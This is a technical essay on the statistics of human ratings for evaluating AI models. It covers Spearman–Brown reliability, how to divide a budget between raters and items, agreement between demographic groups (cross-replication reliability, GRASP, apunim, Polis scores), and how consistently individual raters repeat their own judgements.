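Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rating. Suppose each rating is the item's true score plus an error, and the errors are independent and equally variable. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged but divides the error variance by *k*. If one rating has reliability *r*, true scores make up a share *r* of its variance and errors make up 1 − *r*, so the average has reliability

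$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With *r* at 0.3, five raters give 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and ten give 3/3.7, or 0.81.

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Twenty raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Each additional rater improves reliability less than the one before. In the middle row, going from five raters to ten raises reliability by 0.13, while going from ten to twenty raises it by only 0.08.

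*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) looks for the number of raters needed to measure reliability, not the number needed for a reliable average. It draws random sets of three, four, five or more raters per item, a hundred times for each size, and looks for the smallest size at which the reliability coefficient no longer varies significantly. A coefficient can stabilize at a value as low as 0.1, so an average of that many raters may still be unreliable.

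### When only the average is reported

We can also run the formula backwards to find the reliability of a single rater. If the average of *k* ratings has reliability *R*, a single rater has reliability *R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). If a paper reports an ICC of 0.81 without further explanation, each rater could be highly reliable, or the paper could have averaged ten raters with a reliability of 0.3 each.

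Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items. For scores on a 0-to-5 scale, they report an ICC of 0.957 for the people and 0.944 for the models. They define both the single-rater and the average versions but don't say which one is in their results table. It is almost certainly the average, because the six men have an ICC of 0.904 and the six women 0.933, and the formula predicts about 0.96 for all twelve together. A single-rater ICC for all twelve would exceed both groups' values only if men and women agreed with each other more than with their own group.

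If so, a single person has a reliability of about 0.65 and a single model about 0.74. The panel of people looks slightly more reliable only because it has twice as many members. But panel size does not fully explain the gap for summaries of news articles, where the reported values of 0.930 for people and 0.573 for models imply about 0.53 for one person and 0.18 for one model.

Averaging also affects the measured agreement between people and models. Li and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.853 using the single-rater formula, but they applied it to the people's average ratings and the models' average ratings. When they compared the people's average ratings with each model separately, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.82.

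### What averaging can't fix

Spearman–Brown fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose real quality accounts for 15% of the variance in single ratings, a shared fondness for long responses accounts for another 15%, and the rest is independent noise. Suppose also that quality and length are unrelated. The correlation between two raters, *r*, is then 0.3, because the shared bias raises it just as much as quality does. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.68 for the average of five raters, but quality accounts for only 34% of the variance in that average. As the number of raters grows, the predicted reliability approaches 1, while the share due to quality approaches 50%.

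The formula also assumes that each item has one true score. H3, whose fourteen raters split evenly between 1 and 7, has no such score. If we draw raters at random from a population split this way, the standard deviation of their mean is 1.34 for five raters, 0.80 for fourteen and 0.30 for a hundred. As the panel grows, the mean settles near 4, a score no rater chose. It still estimates the population's average correctly, which may be exactly what a developer wants. But a stable mean is not evidence that people agree, and a dataset full of such items can still have a high average-rater ICC.

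### More items or more raters

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 responses or five for each of 200. If the aim is to estimate a model's mean score, the first plan is better. With *N* items and *K* different raters for each, the variance of the mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma^2/K}{N} = \frac{K\sigma_I^2 + \sigma^2}{NK},$$

where σ² is all the variance that does not come from items. For a fixed budget *NK*, this always rises with *K*. If single-rater reliability is 0.3, the standard error with 1,000 ratings is 0.032 standard deviations of a single rating when *K* is 1, and 0.047 when *K* is 5. A second opinion on an old item tells us less about the model than a first opinion on a new one.

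This changes if items themselves cost money. Suppose preparing an item costs as much as *c* ratings. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost then gives

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\sigma^2/\sigma_I^2}.$$

If the reliability is 0.3 and each item costs as much as ten ratings, the best number of raters per item (*K*) is about 5. Using several raters is worthwhile for prompts that take an expert an hour to write, but usually not for prompts from a log of user requests.

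Published comparisons of whole systems mostly fit this reasoning. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often repeated studies would rank systems in the same order. Rating *n* documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to evaluate explanations of individual neurons in a neural network. Before the main data were collected, the study estimated the expected error of each design. Designs with one or two raters per input had the lowest expected error, and the study used two raters and 90 inputs per neuron, at a cost of about $0.72.

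Collecting too few ratings is a problem however they are divided between raters and items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated typical human evaluations to find their power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. The most common design at a major language-technology conference in 2019 had three raters and 100 items. With typical variation between ratings, this design had too little power unless the systems being compared differed by at least a fifth of the scale.

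### Simulations of the trade-off

Having more raters matters more when the test compares a model with people item by item, because the human average for each item is then the target, and noise in the target hides differences between models. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* (Homan, Wein and colleagues) proposed a power analysis for such tests that allows for variation in both the raters' answers and the model's. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) then applied the idea to real datasets.

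Their simulator generates *K* human ratings for each of *N* items from distributions fitted to a dataset. It draws model A's answers from the same distributions, so A imitates people perfectly, and model B's from slightly distorted versions of them. A good test should therefore show that A is better, and the researchers look for the values of *N* and *K* that give the smallest *p*-value.

Homan and colleagues found that five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many metrics. With 1,000 items, at least 25 raters per item were needed for a significant result on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer and the human mean. On that metric, using as many as 100 raters per item was often a better use of a fixed budget than adding items. Adding items was better when the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human mean. They explain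 that small changes in an item's scores always affect the average error but often don't change which model is closer.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulator to categorical answers, with 100 to 50,000 total ratings and up to 500 raters per item. It compared accuracy, which checks whether the model's most common answer matches the raters', with total variation, which compares the full distributions of answers. The table shows the design that gave a significant result with the fewest ratings when model B's answer probabilities were 70% model A's and 30% noise. Dividing the total ratings by the number of raters per item gives the number of items.

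| Dataset | Accuracy (items × raters) | Total variation (items × raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 × 1 | 8 × 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| Offensiveness in 21 countries | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

Comparing models by accuracy works better with few raters per item, because majority votes obscure small differences between models. If 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's are "toxic", both models' majority votes will nearly always be "toxic" when the number of raters per item, *K*, is large. In one simulation of the toxic comments with 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item and 41% of the time with a hundred.

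In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. This advice holds for metrics that use the whole distribution of answers, but for accuracy, the best design used fewer than three raters on four of the five datasets.

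The designs in the right-hand column are also not ones to copy. A test with six or eight items can succeed in the simulation because model B is worse by the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models may differ on medical questions and be equal on everything else, and a test with eight items could easily miss that. The simulator also draws *K* answers from each model, so part of the benefit of a large *K* comes from sampling the models more often, which requires no extra raters. Pandita and colleagues also found that the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation came with one to eight raters per item, far fewer than the smallest *p*-values required. They have not checked the recommendations by collecting new data.

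### When the same people rate many items

Both simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice one person rates many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real ratings in datasets that identify the raters. In the chatbot safety data, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers sampled raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and compared the results with those from sampling ratings separately for each item.

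Keeping raters together weakened the evidence. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when accuracy was the metric.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the simulation. For accuracy on the chatbot data, *Forest vs Tree* recommends 1,000 ratings with one rater per item, while the 2026 study needed 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per item, even when it did not keep raters together. The 2026 study also found that ignoring who gave each rating makes a comparison look too certain. This more general result is much safer to rely on because it follows from the variance components.

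Spreading the same number of ratings across more people also makes the average more reliable. Suppose differences in how generous raters are account for 10% of the variance in single ratings, and a developer collects one rating for each of 1,000 responses. If five people share the work equally, the standard error of the model's mean score is about 0.14 standard deviations. If a hundred people share it, the standard error is about 0.04. The gain is smaller when the same people judge two competing models, because a rater's general harshness then lowers both scores equally.

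## Agreement between groups of raters

An agreement figure pooled across all raters can't show whether they split into groups with different preferences. Averaging their ratings doesn't resolve such a split either. Suppose a hundred people compare two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. In one dataset, every rater picks the worse response by accident on 15% of prompts. In the other, the raters form two groups of fifty. All hundred agree on half of the prompts, and on the other half the two groups unanimously pick opposite responses. If A and B are equally common labels, raw agreement is about 75% and Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.5 in both datasets.

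A majority vote would be correct on nearly every prompt in the first dataset. In the second, it would tie on half of them, and recruiting more people from the same two groups would not help. To tell the datasets apart, we have to measure agreement separately for pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups. In the first dataset, agreement beyond chance is about 0.5 for both kinds of pair. In the second, it is 1 within groups and 0 between them.

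### Cross-replication reliability

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo built a coefficient for pairs from different groups. They call it cross-replication reliability, because it compares a dataset with a repetition of the same task. For groups X and Y it is

$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}.$$

Here each pair consists of one label from each group. *d*ₒ is the average disagreement over all pairs on the same item, and *d*ₑ is the average over all pairs, whether or not the two labels are on the same item. With one rater per group and unordered categories, κₓ equals Cohen's kappa. For numerical ratings, κₓ measures disagreement by squared difference, as alpha does with interval distances.

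Suppose two raters from each group compare responses to four prompts.

| Prompt | Group X | Group Y | Mismatched cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, A | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | B, B | B, B | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | A, A | B, B | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | B, B | B, A | 2 of 4 |

Observed disagreement is 6/16, or 0.375. Half of X's labels and three eighths of Y's are A, so a random label from X differs from a random label from Y half the time. κₓ is therefore 1 − 0.375/0.5, or 0.25.

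Part of that low figure comes from disagreement inside group Y, whose members split on prompt 4. To remove this part, Wong and colleagues borrow a correction that Spearman devised in 1904 for correlations between imprecise measurements:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}},$$

where *R*_X and *R*_Y are the inter-rater reliabilities within each group. In the example these are 1 and 0.5, so the normalised figure is 0.25/0.71, or 0.35. It estimates how strongly the two groups' average ratings would correlate if each group were large enough for individual noise to cancel out. Two groups with the same views should score about 1, however noisy their members are.

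Four million judgements of facial expressions in videos prompted this work. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur said which of 31 emotions they saw.

| Emotion | Cities | Reliability in each city | κₓ | Normalised κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
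| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, raters in both cities agreed reasonably well with others in their own city and not at all with people in the other city. A reliability figure from either city alone would not have shown this. For awe, raters barely agreed either within or between cities, so most of the disagreement between cities is noise.

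The normalised figure is sensitive to small errors in κₓ when reliability is low. For contemplation, the denominator is about 0.08, so an error of 0.02 in κₓ would move the result by 0.25. Wong and colleagues did not derive confidence intervals, but suggest estimating them by resampling. Their stated range for κₓ of 0 to 1, apart from small-sample error, is not quite right, because κₓ is −1 when two groups always pick opposite labels and each uses A and B equally often.

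A developer can use the same method to check crowdsourced labels against a small trusted group, such as medical experts. Both groups label a random subset of the items, with at least two ratings per item in each group. If the crowd's reliability is much higher than the experts', the crowd may be colluding or following guidelines that oversimplify the task. If the reliabilities match and the normalised κₓ is close to 1, the crowd is a reasonable substitute for the experts on that kind of item.

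### The GRASP framework

With many demographic groups, a developer also needs to know which ones differ enough to matter. GRASP, from Prabhakaran and colleagues, compares each group with everyone outside it. In-group cohesion is the agreement among the group's members, and cross-group cohesion is their agreement with outsiders. Either can use several measures, but the main results use alpha for the first and κₓ for the second. The Group Association Index is the ratio

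$$GAI = \frac{\text{in-group cohesion}}{\text{cross-group cohesion}}.$$

A value of 1 means members agree with one another about as much as with outsiders. A value above 1 means they agree more with one another. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which Prabhakaran and colleagues take as a sign that the group contains subgroups with different views. The Diversity Sensitivity Index of a demographic axis, such as age, is the highest ratio among its groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues propose the index as a guide to which kinds of diversity to prioritise when recruiting raters.

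Small groups can produce high or low ratios by chance, and ordinary significance tests assume that ratings are independent, which isn't true of this data. GRASP therefore uses a permutation test, which shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters many times, leaving each person's ratings intact, and recomputes the statistic each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real profiles do. Because testing dozens of groups produces some small *p*-values by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results.

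They applied the framework to two datasets, DICES-350 and D3. DICES-350, the chatbot safety data mentioned earlier, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The analysis used 104 of the 123 raters, leaving out 19 whom the dataset's creators considered unreliable. Each rater answered questions on sixteen kinds of harm, and a conversation counted as unsafe for that rater if any answer was "unsafe". D3 contains 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Each comment had at least three raters from each of eight world regions.

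In DICES-350, age and gender showed no significant effect on their own, but combining race with gender revealed differences. White men had the highest ratio, at 1.26, followed by Latine women at 1.20 and Black women at 1.13. Asian women had the lowest, at 0.54, and White women had 0.75. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to their readiness to answer "safe", which they did nearly three times as often as "unsafe". This can't fully explain the cohesion, because alpha already corrects for how often a group uses each label. The men must also have agreed on which conversations were unsafe.

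D3 gave more significant results. Among the regions, the ratios for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22) remained significant after the correction. Raters over 50 from the Sinosphere, the region of Chinese cultural influence, had the highest ratio overall, 2.23, while those aged 30 to 50 had a ratio of only 0.41.

### Why the ratio can mislead

The ratio confounds how distinctive a group's views are with how consistently its members rate. Suppose two groups hold identical views, but one has a reliability of 0.6 and the other 0.15. Their cross-group agreement will be about √(0.6 × 0.15), or 0.3, so the first group's ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the second's is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. Under GRASP's interpretation, the first group would be strongly associated with its own perspective and the second would be hiding subgroups, when the only difference is that the second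 group's ratings are noisier. The normalised κₓ, which adjusts for both groups' reliability, is 1.

More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the groups' underlying views, the ratio for group X is approximately

$$GAI_X \approx \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{R_X}{R_Y}}.$$

Multiplying the two groups' ratios cancels the square roots and leaves 1/ρ². In DICES-350, men have a reliability of 0.187 and women 0.160, and the agreement between them is 0.175. The normalised κₓ is 1.01, so there is no sign that men and women differ in view, although their ratios of 1.07 and 0.92 might suggest that the men are cohesive and the women divided.

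The published results don't include the reliability of everyone outside each smaller group, but it should be close to that same 0.175. This value gives a rough normalised figure for the groups that stood out.

| Group in DICES-350 | In-group | Cross-group | GAI | Normalised κₓ (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
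| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

On these estimates, White men's judgements differ somewhat from everyone else's. Latine women and Black women seem to share the general view and apply it more consistently. The low ratios for White and Asian women could come from noisier ratings rather than hidden subgroups. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so values above 1 reflect sampling error or the approximation. We should expect a lot of both, since the data include only nine Asian women.

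The ratio is also unstable where groups disagree most. For contentment, Mexico City's reliability divided by its agreement with Kuala Lumpur is 0.45/−0.03, or about −13. A slightly different sample could have produced a large positive number. The normalised κₓ stays close to zero in both cases.

Another problem with the Diversity Sensitivity Index is that the highest of several noisy ratios tends to be too high, and the bias grows with the number of groups. If no group really differed and each ratio had an independent random error of about 0.1, the index would average 1.06 for an axis with two groups and 1.15 for an axis with ten. A combined axis such as race and gender therefore tends to get a higher index than gender alone, even when no group differs. Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the index as significant whenever the underlying ratio is. Comparing the index with the highest ratio in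 each shuffle would be safer, because both are then maximums over the same number of groups.

One of D3's most striking results is doubtful because it rests on only 41 of the 4,309 raters. These raters, who gave their gender as "other", had a ratio of 2.17, and D3 recommends prioritising their recruitment. But with so few of them, two rarely judged the same comment. The text of D3 also states that the ratio remained significant after correction for multiple tests, while the results table marks it as significant only before the correction. Recruiting more of these raters is a sensible next step, mainly because there are too few data to show whether they differ.

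### Attributing polarisation to groups

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos start from polarisation instead of average agreement. Their measure, apunim, uses nDFU, the score for separate peaks in a histogram of ratings. If men and women disagree about a comment and each group is united, the combined ratings will have two peaks but each group's ratings will have one. Random groups of the same sizes would mix men and women, so they would usually have two peaks as well. Apunim compares the real group with the random ones:

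$$\text{apunim}(g) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(g) - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}},$$

where *P*_obs(*g*) is the average nDFU within group *g* and *P*_random is the average for random groups. Both are averages of scores for single comments. Pooling the ratings first would hide the effect, because men may find one comment toxic and women another, and each group's pooled ratings would then have two peaks.

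The formula contradicts the paper's interpretation of the scores. A group united against the others has a *P*_obs below *P*_random, so its score is negative. But Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos write that a positive score indicates fundamental disagreement with other raters, and that a negative one indicates a group divided within itself. The *Module Documentation* for apunim, the accompanying software, also links positive values to polarisation caused by group differences.

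An example in the apunim software's *Usage Examples* supports the formula. Group A rates two comments low and group B rates them high, with each group nearly unanimous. The printed scores are −1.35 for A and −1.78 for B. The formula gives these values if *P*_obs is 0 for both groups and *P*_random is 0.575 for A and 0.64 for B. Both scores fall outside the range of −1 to 1 stated in the paper. Unless the software treats real data differently, a negative score means a group is more united than expected by chance, and a positive score means it is more divided.

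The table shows the statistically significant results for specific racial and gender groups, interpreted in that way. DICES-990 is a larger set of chatbot conversations from the same project as DICES-350. The last two datasets contain online comments.

| Dataset | More united than random groups | More divided than random groups |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Black raters (−0.04) | Asian raters (0.07) |
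| DICES-990 | Latino raters (−0.13), White raters (−0.12), women (−0.02) | Black raters (0.09), men (0.03) |
| Hate speech (Sap and colleagues) | Women (−0.24) | Men (0.09) |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | None | Black raters (0.21), transgender raters (0.53) |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that race and gender consistently explain polarisation. Race matters in three of the four datasets, but not always in the same direction. Black raters are more united than expected by chance in DICES-350 and more divided in DICES-990. Most of the effects are small, and the largest, for transgender raters, is based on 31 ratings.

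The evidence on religion and education is weaker. In the toxicity data, scores rise steadily from −0.11 for raters who said religion was not important to them to 0.06 for those who said it was very important. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos cite this as a sign that differences grow as groups move further apart, but of the four scores, only the −0.11 is significant. Among levels of education, only raters who had attended college without getting a degree had a clearly significant score (−0.23). An earlier version of the study, which used an older release of the software, reported significant scores for all four levels of religious importance. Because the results changed this much between versions, they need independent replication before anyone uses them to decide which raters to recruit.

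The same study reports "inherent" polarisation, which no grouping of the available raters can explain. For each comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos searched for a set of three or more raters whose ratings had a single peak. They always found one in the DICES data, but sometimes found none in the two datasets of online comments, which typically have five or six raters per comment.

We can infer little about the chatbot conversations from that contrast. DICES raters choose among three answers, so any five of them must include three whose answers form a single peak. Either three gave the same answer, or two did and a third gave a neighbouring one. The search would therefore have found such a group for any conversation, even one that divided the raters evenly.

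### Different uses of the same scale

Groups can also differ in what they mean by the same score. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies how demographic groups use a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Because true severity is unobservable, the paper compares each group's scores with a yes-or-no reference, either the verdict of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the ratings of everyone outside the group.

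Their first measure, weighted recall area, is the probability that an item labelled harmful in the reference gets a higher score than one labelled harmless. Their second, monotonic precision area, tests whether the share of items labelled harmful rises with each step up the scale. Suppose these shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in one group, and 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 90% in another. Both groups separate the safest items from the worst ones, but in the second group, items scored 3 are no more likely to be labelled harmful than items scored 1.

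The second measure is the sum of the differences between each score's share and the highest share seen up to each lower score, divided by the largest total that the scale allows, which is 6 for five points. The first group gets 0.67 and the second 0.53. A perfectly regular rise from 0% to 100% gets 0.83. The maximum of 1 goes to a group whose two lowest scores always mean harmless and whose three highest always mean harmful. This is odd for a measure of fine distinctions, because that group's scores only separate harmless from harmful.

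The main dataset contains ratings of AI-generated images by people grouped by ethnicity, age and gender. When trained raters were the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, although they separated harmful from harmless images about as well as other groups. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that Black raters perceive and the written guidelines cover.

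In the toxicity data, Mishra and colleagues found that groups who considered religion important and groups of LGBTQ+ raters had lower monotonic precision than others, while groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. The reference was again the rest of the crowd, so a low score may mean that a group uses the scale erratically or that it disagrees with the majority about what is toxic, and the measures can't distinguish between the two. They recommend inspecting the items where a group's scores differ from the reference, and they warn against excluding anyone because of low scores.

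Suppose developers turn ratings into preference labels, and a group's middle scores do not track severity as the reference measures it. The group's labels for pairs rated 3 and 1 will then be close to arbitrary when compared with the reference, though its labels for pairs rated 4 and 0 may still agree with it.

### Requiring support in every group

All these statistics describe divisions between groups. A developer who must choose a response or rule despite those divisions can score each option by its support in every group. The simplest such score is the option's lowest approval rate in any group.

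Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, uses a product instead. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software then clusters people by their votes, without using their demographics. Its score for a statement, group-informed consensus, is

$$\prod_g \frac{a_g + 1}{n_g + 2},$$

where *a*_g is the number of people in group *g* who agreed and *n*_g is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 pull small samples towards one half. A statement with one vote, in favour, gets 0.67 in that group instead of 1.

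Suppose one group has 80 voters and another has 20.

| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Overall approval | Minimum | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| T | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.47 |

S wins a simple vote because the larger group dominates it. T wins on both the product and the minimum of the groups' approval rates. These two scores can also rank options differently. Ignoring the small-sample adjustment, an option with 90% approval in one group and 50% in the other has a product of 0.45, while an option with 65% approval in both has a product of 0.42. The first option therefore wins on the product, but the second wins on the minimum.

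The product shrinks as the number of groups grows. Approval of 80% in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from consultations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. The minimum tends to be too low when groups are small. If ten groups have five raters each, and the true approval rate is 80% in all of them, the lowest observed rate averages about 51%.

Anthropic used the Polis score in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for an AI chatbot. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers selected statements with high support in both. They turned these into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and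 the two performed about equally well on language and mathematics.

This shows the procedure is workable, but it doesn't test the scoring rule, because the two constitutions differed in many ways. Most statements also had broad support, so ranking them by overall approval might have produced a similar list.

When the data only record which of two responses each rater prefers, these scores can show that an item is contested but can't resolve the disagreement. For example, if 90% of one group and 20% of another prefer A, then A's minimum across the two groups is 20% and B's is 10%. Finding a response that both groups accept requires more candidate responses, each rated separately.

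### Who chooses the groups

Every method in this section except Polis's clustering depends on groups that an analyst defined in advance, and the choice of groups can determine the result. An analyst who had examined DICES-350 only by age and gender would have found no significant differences. Categories such as "Asian" or "Sinosphere" may also combine people who have little in common, and raters may split by a trait that nobody asked them about. If a score requires support in every group, whoever defines the groups also decides which minorities can block an option.

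Permutation tests can show whether a grouping explains more than random groupings of the same size, but not whether the analyst chose the best one. They offer less protection if the analyst tries many groupings and reports the most interesting. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say they limited how many combinations of traits they explored.

Forming groups from the ratings, as Polis does, avoids imposing demographic categories but risks circularity. Suppose raters answer every item by flipping a coin. If we group them by their answers to one item, each group will be unanimous on that item and completely opposed to the other, even though the raters have no views. We can avoid this by forming the groups from some items and measuring agreement on the rest, where the coin-flippers would no longer appear divided.

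For demographic groups, the best safeguard is to name them before collecting ratings and explain why their agreement matters for the intended use. For example, a developer building a chatbot for several countries has good reason to compare raters by country, even if another division would produce a higher ratio.

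## Whether raters agree with themselves

Agreement between raters can't show whether two people who disagree hold different views or have no settled views. Suppose two people compare pairs of responses to 100 prompts and choose the same response on 50. They may have firm opinions that coincide on half of the prompts, or they may both be choosing at random. If each person picks the first response half the time, kappa is about 0 either way. But if they judge the same prompts again a month later, people with firm opinions will repeat nearly all of their own choices, while people who choose at random will repeat about half. A developer could train a separate reward model for each person if their opinions are firm, but random labels contain no preferences for a model to learn.

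Intra-rater reliability, or how consistently a person gives the same answer to the same item, also limits how much different people can agree. Suppose each rater's repeated scores correlate at 0.6. By Spearman's correction, which the normalised κₓ also uses, two such raters will correlate at only about 0.6 even if their underlying views are identical. If the two raters correlate at 0.3, their underlying views correlate at about 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Without repeated ratings, we might attribute the whole shortfall from 1 to different views.

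A rater can have a real preference and still show low self-agreement. For example, a rater who would choose A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, but gives the same label twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

### A filter based on repeated ratings

In their work on consensus statements, Bakker and colleagues had participants rate all the drafts for a question in random order, then rate them again in a new random order. They computed a weighted kappa for each person, with penalties proportional to the number of scale points between the two ratings. In early batches these kappas formed two clusters, with a gap at about 0.6, so the researchers dropped everyone below that value and trained the reward model without their ratings. They kept 1,028 of 1,524 people (67%) in the training data and 1,164 of 1,687 (69%) in the evaluation data.

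Bakker and colleagues meant the filter to catch people who weren't paying attention. The two clusters are evidence that it does, since someone who clicks at random will have a kappa near 0. But the filter can also remove attentive people, because kappa depends on how much of the scale a person uses. Suppose one rater spreads ratings evenly over all seven points and another uses only 5 and 6, equally often. Both repeat two thirds of their ratings exactly and change the rest by one point. The first rater passes with a kappa of 0.85, while the second fails with a kappa of 0.33. Kappa is undefined for someone who rates every draft 6 both times.

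The filter may therefore remove people who mildly like most drafts, though there is good reason to keep them in a study of consensus. It may also remove people who are torn about the question, or who revise their first ratings after seeing the other drafts. Chance also affects who is removed, because each person rated only about 24 drafts twice in a training session, six for each of four questions, and a kappa from so few pairs is imprecise.

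Passing the filter doesn't show that a person's views last, because people gave both ratings in the same session and could have remembered their first answer. A longer gap would test stability better, but it would also give people time to change their minds for good reasons.

### Four types of response

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answers.

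In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion. He had found that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were close to random. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. The wording can change it, as when people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate. A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may still be unsettled.

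Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each type differently. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen raters when they find artefacts. They would train on genuine preferences, using methods that allow for differences between people.

### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two datasets in which the same person had scored identical or similar material. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes the first, in which 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see, so a difference of a few points means little. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various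 prompts are, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The person scored the same response twice in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. In the other 71, the responses differed and the person may have liked one better, so the PRISM figure is not a rate of self-contradiction.

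The same problem probably affects the more striking claim that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar prompts. In the appendix, the rate is 55% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Most of these pairs are probably different models' answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart. Participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 prompts with four answers each would yield about 48,000 pairs.

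The strictest test uses 44 pairs of scores. In each pair, one person scored the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average.

| Type | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
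| Measurement artefact | 4 | A model repeating the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to identical text. They don't show how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the pairs that differed by at least 15 points. Without the number of exact repeats whose scores matched, we can't tell whether 44 is a large share.

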